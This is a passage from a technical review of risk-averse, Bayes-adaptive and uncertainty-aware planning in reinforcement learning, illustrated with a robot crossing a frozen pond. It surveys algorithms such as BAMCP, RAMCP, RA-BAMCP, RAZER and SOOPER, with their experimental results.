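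A longer list would reduce the errors that arise when the true model falls between candidates, but planning with it takes more computation. RATTL's exact algorithm works on a grid of beliefs. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, the grid has 66 points for three types and 92,378 for ten. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an ambiguity set that contains weighted mixtures of the listed models. With all mixtures allowed, the three slip rates on the pond would cover everything from 0.02 to 0.3, including 0.15. For a single crossing, the worst mixture is the worst listed rate, so a planner that kept all three candidates would already be protected against 0.15. It loses that protection when it deletes 0.3. If it never deletes a candidate, it stays as cautious as the static planner and still has no protection against a slip rate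 of 0.5 or a hole missing from the list.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that doesn't need an exact model of the environment among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis leaves some probabilities unspecified, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value. As evidence comes in, the agent revises its view of the hypotheses without having to settle on one exact set of probabilities. In an environment with unspecified probabilities, its worst-case regret, the reward it lost compared with the best choice, was lower than that of classical reinforcement learning agents. The implementation handles only decisions without states, so it can't yet plan a route.

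## Planning that takes future learning into account

Choi and Li's aircraft updates its beliefs as it flies, but it plans as if the current list of threats will not change. A Bayes-adaptive planner instead makes the belief part of the state, as RATTL does, so each step down the search tree changes what the agent knows as well as where it is. The value of an action therefore includes the value of what the agent will learn from it.

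The planner usually stores the history, the sequence of states and actions so far, because the history and the prior together determine the belief. As in RATTL, it averages the transition probabilities over the candidate models. This gives an ordinary MDP with a far larger state space, known as a Bayes-adaptive MDP. A policy that maximises expected return in this MDP is Bayes-optimal, and explores only where the information is expected to add more later reward than is lost by exploring.

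### Paying for information

Suppose the ice is either firm, with a slip rate of 0.05, or thawing, with a slip rate of 0.3, and the robot assigns firm ice a probability of 0.6. The short path is worth 8.5 on firm ice and 1 on thawing ice. Before crossing, the robot can drill a test hole, which reveals the type of ice but reduces its total reward by 0.5.

A planner with a fixed model uses the average slip rate of 0.15, which makes the short path worth 5.5 and the long path worth 6. Drilling doesn't change its model, so drilling before taking the long path only lowers the value from 6 to 5.5, and the robot never drills. The Bayes-adaptive planner takes into account that the robot can choose a different path depending on the drilling result. This makes drilling worth 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 6 − 0.5 = 7, so the robot drills.

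Without a drill, the robot can only learn by crossing. It can decide whether to experiment by comparing the expected value of each plan. If it has two crossings to make, trying the short path first and then choosing the better path is worth about 11.5, compared with 12 for taking the long path twice, because one crossing gives too little evidence to justify the risk. With a hundred crossings to make, the robot could take the short path twenty times and stay with it if it slipped at most twice. Assuming it can climb out of the hole, this plan earns about 95 more on average than always taking the long path.

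### Searching over beliefs

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced the standard tree search for this problem, Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (BAMCP). Applying Bayes' rule at every node would be too slow for most priors, so BAMCP uses root sampling, which draws one model from the belief at the start of each simulation and keeps it until the simulation ends.

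This works because each model's share of the simulations reaching a node approximates its posterior probability there. In 1,000 simulated short crossings, about 600 use firm ice and 400 use thawing ice. About 30 of the firm crossings and 120 of the thawing ones end in a slip. Firm ice therefore accounts for 30 of the 150 simulations that reach the "slipped" node, or 0.2, which matches the probability given by Bayes' rule. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a proof of the general result, which holds because the search chooses actions without using the identity of the model it has drawn.

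Guez and colleagues proved that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal solution. But that solution is risk-neutral, and its quality depends on the prior.

### An adversary that distorts the belief

Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, wanted to protect such an agent against a bad prior. They point out that a robust planner with a fixed set of models gains nothing from evidence that only makes some of them less likely, since the worst model is still in the set. Their algorithm, Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), uses the probabilities as well. It first averages over the randomness within each model, and then applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the resulting averages:

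max over π of CVaR_α( E[return | model, π] )

This is equivalent to a game in which an adversary reweights the prior, multiplying any model's probability by at most 1/α. In the pond example, where thawing ice has a prior probability of 0.4, the adversary can raise that probability to 0.5 at α = 0.8 and to 1 at α = 0.4.

| Plan | Firm ice | Thawing ice | Average | α = 0.8 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
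| Long path | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Short path | 8.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Drill, then choose | 8 | 5.5 | 7 | 6.75 | 5.5 |

The mildly cautious robot still drills. Below α = 0.5 it doesn't, because it plans mostly for the case in which it loses 0.5 by running the test and takes the long path anyway.

The best policy depends on the adversary's weights and the worst weights depend on the policy, so RAMCP looks for an equilibrium by fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average strategy so far. Each round has four steps:

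1. For every candidate model, the algorithm simulates every possible sequence of actions and weights the results by the adversary's current probability for that model.
2. It updates a running average of how well the agent's policy does under each model.
3. It recalculates the action values from the bottom of the tree upwards.
4. It solves a linear programme that shifts as much probability as α allows to the models where the agent does worst.

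All rounds share one tree, so the planner doesn't have to solve a new planning problem each time the weights change. Sharma and colleagues prove that this version, RAMCP-F, converges to an optimal policy. A faster version, RAMCP-I, updates the action values during the simulations but has no such proof.

The test problem for both versions was a slot machine with two pulls, four arms and two possible models, where two of the arms reveal which model is correct. In one run with α = 0.25, the adversary's best response kept jumping between extremes while its average settled, which is why the algorithm needs the averaging. As α fell, the agent earned less on average under the prior but more under the worse model. The two versions performed about equally well.

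The larger test was a simplified medical problem. A patient's health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. The agent chooses among three treatments without knowing which of fifteen response profiles the patient has. The prior gives one profile a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054. RAMCP-I planned four steps ahead, with 500 runs at each risk level. The risk-neutral agent did best when the prior was right, but its performance fell quickly as the true distribution moved away from the prior. At α = 0.2, the agent was less sensitive to errors in the prior but earned less reward when the prior was right. At α = 0.6, it kept some of this protection and gave up only a little reward. Agents that used an exponential penalty for risk did worse than RAMCP throughout.

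These results support RAMCP's purpose fairly directly because the tests deliberately made the prior wrong, but they don't include a conventional robust planner. The exhaustive simulation also limits the algorithm to short plans, since three treatments give 81 sequences per model over four steps and 59,049 over ten.

### An adversary with a budget for the whole run

RAMCP does not account for the risk from randomness within a model. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply CVaR to the total return, which covers bad outcomes from both bad models and bad luck. They prove that this is equivalent to facing an adversary that can distort both the prior and the transition probabilities, provided the product of the distortions is at most 1/α for every model and every history.

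At α = 0.2, the product of the adversary's distortion factors can be at most 5. On the pond, the adversary could raise the probability of thawing ice from 0.4 to 0.6, a factor of 1.5, and the slip rate on thawing ice from 0.3 to 1, a factor of 3.33. With a similar distortion for firm ice, the overall chance of a slip rises from 0.15 to 0.75, and the short path is worth −12.5.

Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP) needs only one kind of distortion, because changing the belief-averaged transition probabilities covers both kinds. It tracks the adversary's remaining budget by adding a number y to the state, starting at y = α. The adversary may multiply the probability of any next state by up to 1/y. If it multiplies the probability of the state that actually follows by ξ, y becomes yξ. An adversary that multiplies the chance of a slip by 5 has no budget left after the slip,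 because y has reached 1, and the agent plans for the average from there. After a safe crossing, which the adversary has made less likely, y is smaller and the budget is larger. Tracking the budget keeps the total distortion within the limit for the whole run, which avoids the compounding that occurs when a planner applies CVaR afresh at each step.

The search tree has agent, adversary and chance nodes. The search uses the UCT rule at agent nodes and reverses it at adversary nodes to favor low values. At each new chance node, it calculates the posterior given the history so far, then samples the next state from the distorted probabilities.

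The adversary can choose from a continuous range of distortions, so the search starts with a few and adds more as visits to a node accumulate. With the setting used in the experiments, a node with 100,000 visits has about ten. To pick a new one, the algorithm fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the values of those already tried and selects the most promising for the adversary. In the navigation test below, at α = 0.03, choosing distortions at random instead lowered the score from 23.5 to 16.1, even with twice as many simulations.

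### Bets and roads

In Rigter and colleagues' betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The prior for the chance of winning has an average of 10/11 (about 91%), but it is so spread out that one loss lowers the estimate to 45%.

In the navigation game, a car chooses between four types of road, whose speeds it must learn. A stretch of highway takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time and a stretch of lane takes 7, 7 or 8. Under the prior, the highway is faster on average (about 4.3 units, against 7.2 for the lane) but much riskier.

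Each of the 2,000 test runs drew a new true model from the prior. The scores are the CVaR of the return at the level each risk-averse method was set to optimise:

| Game and α | RA-BAMCP | Value iteration over beliefs | Fixed average model | Policy gradient | BAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Betting, 0.2 | 20.09 | 20.77 | 19.33 | 19.85 | 17.07 |
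| Navigation, 0.03 | 23.51 | not feasible | 20.65 | 23.92 | 5.56 |
| Navigation, 0.2 | 27.76 | not feasible | 20.42 | 24.70 | 21.46 |

RA-BAMCP scores highest in only one row, but it is close to the best in the other three, and each of the rivals that could run on both games did badly in at least one row. The planner with a fixed average model optimises CVaR but ignores learning. In the betting game, it calculates a 0.8% chance of losing the first two bets. The prior implies 5%, because a first loss makes a second much more likely. Ignoring future learning can therefore make a planner take too much risk as well as explore too little.

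Caution lowered the average return. In the navigation game, BAMCP's mean return was 50.2, compared with 38.3 for RA-BAMCP at α = 0.2 and 29.6 at α = 0.03. In the betting game, RA-BAMCP's mean return at α = 0.03 was 10.00, so it almost never bet, and an agent that doesn't bet probably learns nothing about the odds.

The true models in the tests came from the prior, so the tests don't show how the planner performs when the prior is wrong, which was Sharma and colleagues' main concern.

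### Which kind of caution fades

Suppose the robot gathers evidence that the ice is firm, and plans again each time with α = 0.2. The long path is always worth 6. The value of the short path depends on what the risk measure covers:

| Probability of thawing ice | Plain average | CVaR over models (RAMCP) | CVaR of the return (RA-BAMCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 1 | −12.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.75 | 4.75 | −1.25 |
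| 0.01 | 8.43 | 8.13 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

When RAMCP's objective covers only one model, the adversary has nothing to reweight, and the value equals the plain average. The robot starts taking the short path when the probability of thawing ice falls below about 0.07. Someone still has to choose α, but not a threshold for the uncertainty.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same endpoint with an exponential measure of risk. Their objective is

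(1/β) ln E over models[ exp( β E[return | model] ) ]

where a negative β means aversion to risk. Once the belief has settled on the true model, the best policy is the risk-neutral one. On the way there, they expect risk-averse agents to explore less, although in their grid experiment the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the caution fades: on average, the cautious value is the true value minus an error that grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate.

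A robot that optimizes CVaR of the return stays partly cautious however much it learns. Even when it is certain that the ice is firm, the adversary can raise the slip rate from 0.05 to 0.25, so the short path is worth 2.5 and the robot takes the long one. Learning removes the robot's caution about the model but not its caution about slipping, because that depends on α, which data don't change.

ADA-MCTS drops both when it switches to nominal transitions, and the robot then accepts a 5% chance of a fall. That is reasonable if the −20 reward fully accounts for the harm of a fall. If the designer wants the robot to avoid falls even if that lowers average reward, the switch removes a protection that the data give no reason to remove. A fixed α, by contrast, makes a robot that should only maximize average reward give up 2.5 on every crossing of firm ice, however much it learns.

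### The cost of planning over beliefs

The state in a Bayes-adaptive MDP includes what the agent has learned, so a car that reaches the same junction by two routes, having learned different things on the way, is in two different states rather than one, as it would be in an ordinary MDP. With up to four directions and three possible durations at each junction, ten steps allow up to 62 billion histories. RA-BAMCP ran 100,000 simulations for the first decision and 25,000 for each later one, and took about 256 seconds per run at α = 0.03, compared with 74 for BAMCP. In the small betting game, value iteration over beliefs took almost two and a half hours.

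RA-BAMCP also can't use root sampling, because it needs the averaged transition probabilities at each node to work out what the adversary may do. This restricts it to beliefs that are easy to update. For the roads, the update only adds 1 to a count, but a Bayesian neural network like the one in ADA-MCTS would need something close to retraining at every new chance node. Rigter and colleagues regard both this restriction and the growth in histories as limitations, and suggest guiding the search with a neural network.

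### Newer guarantees for cautious search

The main guarantee for RA-BAMCP's search is that, with suitable settings, it eventually tries a nearly optimal distortion. More recent work proves how fast a risk-aware search converges, but it assumes the agent already has a model or simulator.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, use CVaR to limit the cost of the worst outcomes and add a Wasserstein ambiguity set to allow for errors in estimating the tail from few samples. They prove that the limit holds approximately with high probability.

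*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stores a whole distribution of returns for each action in the search tree instead of just an average. It proves that, for CVaR applied at each step, the error at the root after n simulations is of order 1/√n, as in ordinary search. Where that per-step value could be calculated exactly, the paper compares the root estimate with it. The paper also scores the recommended actions by the CVaR of the whole run, which the theorem doesn't cover. On five benchmarks, its two algorithms improved the worst outcomes, while ordinary searches remained competitive on average return. The baselines all planned with single-number value estimates, so the tests don't show whether the new algorithms beat other risk-averse planners such as RA-BAMCP.

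Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use an exponential measure of the total cost, which allows a simple recursion without the extra variable y:

ERM_β(cost) = (1/β) ln E[ exp(β × cost) ]

In a simulated task of packing groceries, raising β from 1 to 25 cut the number of crushed or spilled items from 40 to 7 over 500 runs. An adapted version of an older algorithm did about as well, with counts of 40 and 5. There is also a proof of convergence at a rate of 1/√n, but one of the bounds, for a single decision, includes a factor of exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost. With β = 25 and R = 1, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound is uninformative for a search with 5,000 simulations.

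The Frozen Lake results for Dam and colleagues' robust search show how much a finite search can differ from the result it would approach with unlimited simulation. When the planner's slip probability of 0.3 was correct, ordinary search reached the goal in 10% of runs, while two of the robust versions reached it in 32% and 35%. With enough simulation, ordinary search should do at least as well as the robust versions when its model is correct.

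None of these searches becomes less cautious as the agent learns, because none of them includes a belief over models. It should be possible to add one, since a Bayes-adaptive MDP is still an MDP and the search that Santos and colleagues propose needs only sampled next states, not explicit probabilities. That search could therefore use root sampling, which would avoid calculating a posterior at every node while keeping the aversion to both kinds of uncertainty. The number of histories would still grow exponentially, and Santos and colleagues did not test this combination.

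## Seeking what is unknown while avoiding what is random

Most of the planners discussed so far treat uncertainty about the model as a reason to act cautiously. Other researchers argue that it should attract the agent, because the agent learns about unfamiliar places by visiting them. *UBP2* (2026) lists recent methods that subtract epistemic uncertainty from the reward and others that add it as an exploration bonus. A Bayes-adaptive planner would calculate the value of each visit, but that is rarely computationally feasible, and a bonus is a substitute that needs little computation.

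### Curiosity and noise

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for visiting places where its model predicts badly. This fails when the agent finds something it can never predict, such as a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this "noisy-TV problem" as a confusion of aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured the damage from seeking randomness on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half of the grid has a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, while each cell in the other half displays a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent's model was tested on the fixed patterns. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error had an average error of 7.11, about the same as guessing 0.5 for every pixel, while an agent that wandered at random had an error of 2.35. The paper's own method subtracts an estimate of the error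 that would remain after training, so that only learnable errors earn a bonus, and it reduced the average error to 1.86.

A bonus can also reward information gain, the amount by which the agent expects an observation to reduce the entropy of its belief about the model. In the earlier drilling example, the robot was 60% sure that the ice was firm rather than thawing. One short crossing then has an expected information gain of 0.059 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Once the probability of thawing ice has fallen to 0.01, the expected gain is only 0.003 nats, although the robot still slips on about one crossing in twenty. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of the dynamics. A bonus for prediction error may never shrink to zero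 where transitions are noisy.

### How RAZER scores a plan

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization*, combine a bonus for epistemic uncertainty with a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. They also released the paper as *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023). Their planner, RAZER, draws random sequences of actions, scores them, fits a bell curve to the best ones and draws again from that curve. After a few rounds it carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It keeps the sequences with the lowest total cost:

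total cost = expected cost − w_E Σ σ_E + w_A Σ σ_A + w_S Σ [ P(violation) > δ ]

The sums run over the steps of the plan. σ_E and σ_A are standard deviations for the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and the weights w_E and w_A set how strongly the agent seeks the first and avoids the second. The square bracket equals 1 if the probability of entering a forbidden region is above δ, and 0 otherwise. With a large w_S, the planner rejects almost any plan that exceeds this limit.

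RAZER computes all four terms with an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance. For every candidate sequence, it simulates many copies of the agent, called particles. At each step, a randomly chosen network predicts where a particle will go, and the planner draws the particle's next state from that prediction. The average cost of the particles is the expected cost, and the average of the predicted variances gives σ_A.

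The spread of the particles can't serve as σ_E, because both noise and disagreement between the networks scatter them. RAZER therefore also runs each network forward on its mean predictions, without sampling noise, and measures how much the networks' predicted means and variances differ.

For the safety term, it fits a bell curve to the particles at each step and calculates how much of the curve lies inside the forbidden region. Vlastelica and colleagues deliberately do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty here. This makes sense, since a fall does the same harm whether it comes from noise or ignorance.

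The constraint can let an agent become less cautious as it learns. In the earlier ensemble example, the robot expected to slide 5 cm on both a new patch of ice and a familiar, erratic one, with a total variance of 11 on each. If the edge of the hole is 10 cm away, the chance of sliding in is about 6.6% on either patch. This exceeds δ = 0.05, so RAZER avoids both. Suppose practice further from the hole reduces the epistemic variance on the new patch from 9 to 0.5. The total variance drops to 2.5 and the chance of sliding in drops to about 0.08%, so RAZER allows the crossing. It still avoids the erratic patch because practice doesn't reduce the noise there. However, someone has to tell the planner where the hole is, so a bonus can still draw the robot towards a hole that nobody has listed.

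### Bridges, boxes and a running robot

Vlastelica and colleagues designed a maze with three bridges over lava. The longest has walls, a shorter one has none, and the shortest is exposed to random gusts of wind. They compared RAZER with PETS, a planner that uses the same kind of ensemble but minimises only the expected cost. While learning, PETS settled on the bridge without walls and gathered little data elsewhere. RAZER covered more of the maze as the weight on its bonus increased.

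They then gave both planners the same model, trained on data from an exploring agent. PETS reached the goal in only 58% of runs because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. RAZER reached it in up to 96%, depending on w_A. With a very large w_A, RAZER became so cautious that it only moved slowly.

The improvement from 58% to 96% is evidence for penalising noise, not for curiosity, since both planners benefited from the exploratory data. Part of the improvement may also come from PETS having too few particles. With 20 particles, a plan with a 5% chance of a fall looks safe 36% of the time, and a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick one whose risk the particles missed. RAZER's noise penalty works even if no particle falls.

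In a second test, a robot arm had to move a box across a table, and noise loosened its grip in part of the area. RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only where there was no noise. It dropped the box in less than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise. In a third test, a four-legged robot had to lean over a fragile object without touching it. RAZER almost always avoided the object but lost some accuracy. Both tests used copies of the true simulator instead of a learned model, so they provide no evidence about epistemic uncertainty.

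The best test of safety with a learned model used a simulated running robot whose actions became noisy above a certain speed. With the noise penalty, RAZER earned higher returns sooner than PETS, which made the robot run too fast and lose its balance. Under a low virtual ceiling, RAZER also broke the height limit far less often.

Vlastelica and colleagues conclude that separating the two uncertainties is essential, but none of these comparisons includes a planner that rewards total uncertainty. Bhaskara and Wang's grid gives more direct evidence that a curious agent needs to separate them. The noise penalty also has a weakness, because it applies to unpredictable states whether or not they affect the reward. On the pond, RAZER would avoid an unpredictable patch in the middle of the ice even if there were no hole nearby.

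### The same plan under the opposite rule

Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, also started from PETS but made the agent avoid what it doesn't know. Their planner maximises

score = Σ reward − β ω

where ω is the variance of the particles' predicted states, averaged over the plan. They divide the variance at each step by its usual size at that depth, so that the planner doesn't penalise distant steps merely for being harder to predict.

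Suppose the robot can cross the new patch, the erratic patch or some familiar smooth ice. The table uses β = 1, a usual variance of 5.5 and RAZER weights of 1. It gives RAZER's cost as a score, so higher is better, and leaves out the safety term and any disagreement about the variances.

| Route | Expected reward | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Radic Webster and Flach | RAZER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
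| New patch | 7 | 9 | 2 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Erratic patch | 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Smooth ice | 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

RAZER ranks the new patch first by a wide margin. Radic Webster and Flach's rule sends the robot over the smooth ice, with the new and erratic patches tied for last. They tie because the variance of the particles includes noise. Radic Webster and Flach acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate the two uncertainties, and note that averaging the particles from each network first would give a cleaner estimate. If the penalty included only the epistemic variance, the erratic patch would come first, at 6.9.

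They tested the rule on a cart that balances a pole. They trained the ensemble on random movements, after removing all data in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side. In three runs with different random seeds, the penalty reduced the time the pole spent in the missing range but also reduced the reward. The missing range wasn't especially dangerous, so this is evidence that the planner stays close to its training data, not that it prevents accidents.

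The models also stayed fixed during the test, so the agent couldn't learn that the missing range was harmless. Radic Webster and Flach agree that better performance would require exploration, and suggest setting β according to how much risk is acceptable. Even if the models kept learning, this caution might not fade, because ω stays the same if uncertainty halves everywhere and the usual variance is kept up to date.

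An agent can seek uncertainty when it explores and avoid it when it trains on imagined rollouts. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, reward their agent for visiting places where an ensemble disagrees, but discard imagined rollouts with unusually high disagreement before training the policy. A real visit to an unfamiliar place provides data, whereas an imagined one may only repeat the model's errors. In a driving simulator, their agent had an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the system they built on. Each half of the method helped on its own, and the two together did best. The agent's crash score was worse than DreamerV3's, at 3,064 compared with 2,449, but it drove further and the rate per metre was about the same.

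### Expected free energy

In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, an agent chooses plans with low expected free energy. This quantity combines how much the agent prefers the observations it expects with how much it expects to learn. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, used it to plan with a model learned from scratch. Apart from constants, the cost of one step is

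cost = −reward − information gain about transitions − information gain about observations

The model is a neural network with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, so both gains have exact formulas. The gain about transitions is (d/2) ln(1 + u), where d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal state and u is large for states and actions unlike those in the data and small for familiar ones. With d = 3, the gain is 1.04 nats at u = 1 and 0.015 at u = 0.01.

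The experiments tested the agent on four standard control problems where the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal. Each score is the share of steps spent at the goal in the tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. The bonus for PETS rewards ensemble disagreement, with a weight tuned separately for each problem.

| Problem | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
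|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random actions on three problems. It plans 40 steps ahead, and if no imagined plan reaches the goal, every plan has the same reward and the agent stays near its starting point. On the cart-pole, random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent discovers the goal without trying to explore. When Nuijten and de Vries gave the pendulum and cart-pole rewards that increased towards the goal, the agent succeeded in every run without the information terms. The terms were therefore useful only when the reward didn't guide the agent towards the goal. The mountain car results are less informative, because a car that passes the hilltop tends to stay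 in the goal region by itself.

The full agent moves from exploring to pursuing reward without a switching threshold. After the pendulum's first episode, the median information gain about transitions was 0.105 nats in unvisited states and 0.038 in visited ones. By the tenth episode, the information terms added only about 0.03 nats per step, while reaching the goal was worth about 7.

Someone still has to decide how much to value information, and Nuijten and de Vries point out that the scale of the reward acts as an exploration weight. With the information terms at their normal size, or reduced to as little as a tenth of it, the agent solved the three problems they checked in every run. At ten times the normal size, it held the pendulum upright in only four of six runs and the cart-pole in two of six.

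The model assumes the same amount of noise in every state, so noise can't affect which plan has the lowest cost. If noise varied between states, the full formula would penalise noisy observations but reward noisy transitions, because it subtracts the whole entropy of the next state, including the part the agent can't learn from. The agent would then need a correction like RAZER's to avoid favouring erratic ice.

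### Looking for a hidden goal

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar bonus to robots that see only part of their surroundings. If a robot has to find a fridge that is out of view, a model that predicts a single future may place the fridge where it usually stood in the training data. EpicWorldModel instead draws several possible futures for each plan. The planner minimises their squared distance from an image of the goal, measured in the model's compressed representation, minus β times their variance, so it favours movements that could reveal something new.

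In a large maze, two versions of the system reached the goal in 84% and 86% of tests, compared with 64.5% for LeWorldModel, which predicts a single future. In a simulated kitchen, the bonus raised successes from one in six to five in six when less than half of the fridge was visible at the start. When the fridge was almost fully visible, successes fell from 21 to 19 out of 22. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, since a robot that can already see the fridge has little to gain from looking around. Over all 39 runs, the bonus raised successes only from 29 to 31, while LeWorldModel had 13, so most of the improvement came from predicting several futures.

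The variance comes from repeated samples of one model, so it doesn't separate what the robot could find out from what is random. Looking around resolves the uncertainty about the fridge, but a television showing static could also raise the variance. The planner also uses a fixed β, and Feng and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work. The kitchen results suggest that β should fall once the goal comes into view.

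### Mistakes the agent can and cannot undo

The evidence for curiosity comes mostly from simulations in which the agent can try again. In the bridge maze, RAZER's agent starts a new run after at most 80 steps, even if it has fallen into the lava. A fall therefore does little harm and provides useful data, but the harm could outweigh the value of the data if the agent couldn't recover.

Suppose the robot has a hundred crossings to make and can't climb out of the hole. Even on firm ice, each short crossing has a 5% chance of losing all later rewards. The short path earns 2.5 more than the long one on average, so it is worth taking only when the remaining crossings are worth less than 50, which is true only for the last seven. Until then, the robot should take the long path on either type of ice, so learning the type has almost no value. The information gain from a crossing is still 0.059 nats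 at the start, the same as if the robot could climb out, so a simple bonus for information gain encourages the same experiment in both cases. A Bayes-adaptive planner would account for the difference, provided its models included being stuck in the hole.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because any action it gives up on might be the best one. Unless some course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which they regard as incapacitation. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get from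 any state to any other. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose curiosity fades before it has tried everything, but a single visit to a fatal state can still destroy such an agent.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) note that optimism, or treating unknown options as promising, relies on the same assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes. In their model, an agent faces a series of situations and can act or abstain in each. Abstaining earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar, so the agent can limit its losses by acting only in ones close enough to those it knows. They prove that if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss.

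Caution is also not enough when every situation is very unfamiliar. Trying an action once may lose as much as the agent could gain over all later rounds, but never acting may forgo a reward of 1 every round. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks to zero in this case. The agent needs information that it can't safely gather itself, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets it consult a mentor.

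## Falling back on a trusted policy or a human mentor

ADA-MCTS works out its cautious actions itself, using a model that may be wrong. An agent can instead hand the decision to something people already trust, such as a slow but reliable controller or a human expert. On the pond, this could be a program that always takes the long path, or a guide who knows the ice. The agent then needs a rule for when to hand over control, and it should do so less often as it learns.

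### A conservative policy as the fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm that starts with a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on stored data. This policy is safe but usually gets less reward than the agent could.

SOOPER works in a constrained MDP, which scores harm separately from reward. Every step has a cost c, and the expected discounted sum of costs over a run must stay within a budget d.

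After n episodes, the agent has a nominal model μₙ, which predicts the next state, and an estimate σₙ of its epistemic uncertainty. A model f is plausible if, for every state and action,

| f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a) | ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a)

and if it also met this condition in all earlier episodes. Suppose the nominal model predicts that a step will carry the robot 0.70 metres. If σ is 0.05 and β is 2, any distance from 0.60 to 0.80 metres is plausible.

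Finding the plausible model with the highest cost would take too much computation. SOOPER therefore predicts costs with the nominal model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

The expectation assumes that the agent takes action a once and follows the conservative policy from then on. Wendl and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, the penalised cost of the conservative policy is at least its expected cost under the worst plausible model.

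During a real run, the agent keeps track of the discounted costs so far, C. It carries out the action that its learned policy proposes if

C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

and otherwise lets the conservative policy choose. In other words, the robot may take a step if it could then retreat without exceeding the budget, on average.

Suppose a fall counts as damage of 1, a bump as 0.06, and the budget for one run is 0.1. Ignoring the discount, the predicted damage from taking one step along the short path and then retreating is 0.02. If the uncertainty penalty is 0.1, the total is 0.12, which exceeds the budget, so the robot falls back on the long path. Once data have reduced the penalty to 0.03, the total is 0.05 and the robot takes the step. If it has already bumped into something on the same run, the bump raises the total to 0.11 and the robot falls back again. SOOPER applies its threshold to predicted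 harm, which includes uncertainty, whereas ADA-MCTS applies its threshold to uncertainty alone.

### How the agent outgrows its fallback

SOOPER trains its learned policy on imagined rollouts, with a bonus for visiting states where σₙ is high. Part of the bonus helps the agent find better rewards, and the rest encourages it to collect data that enlarge the set of policies it can show to be safe. Many earlier methods enlarged this set in a separate phase that ignored reward, so the agent could perform very badly until the phase ended.

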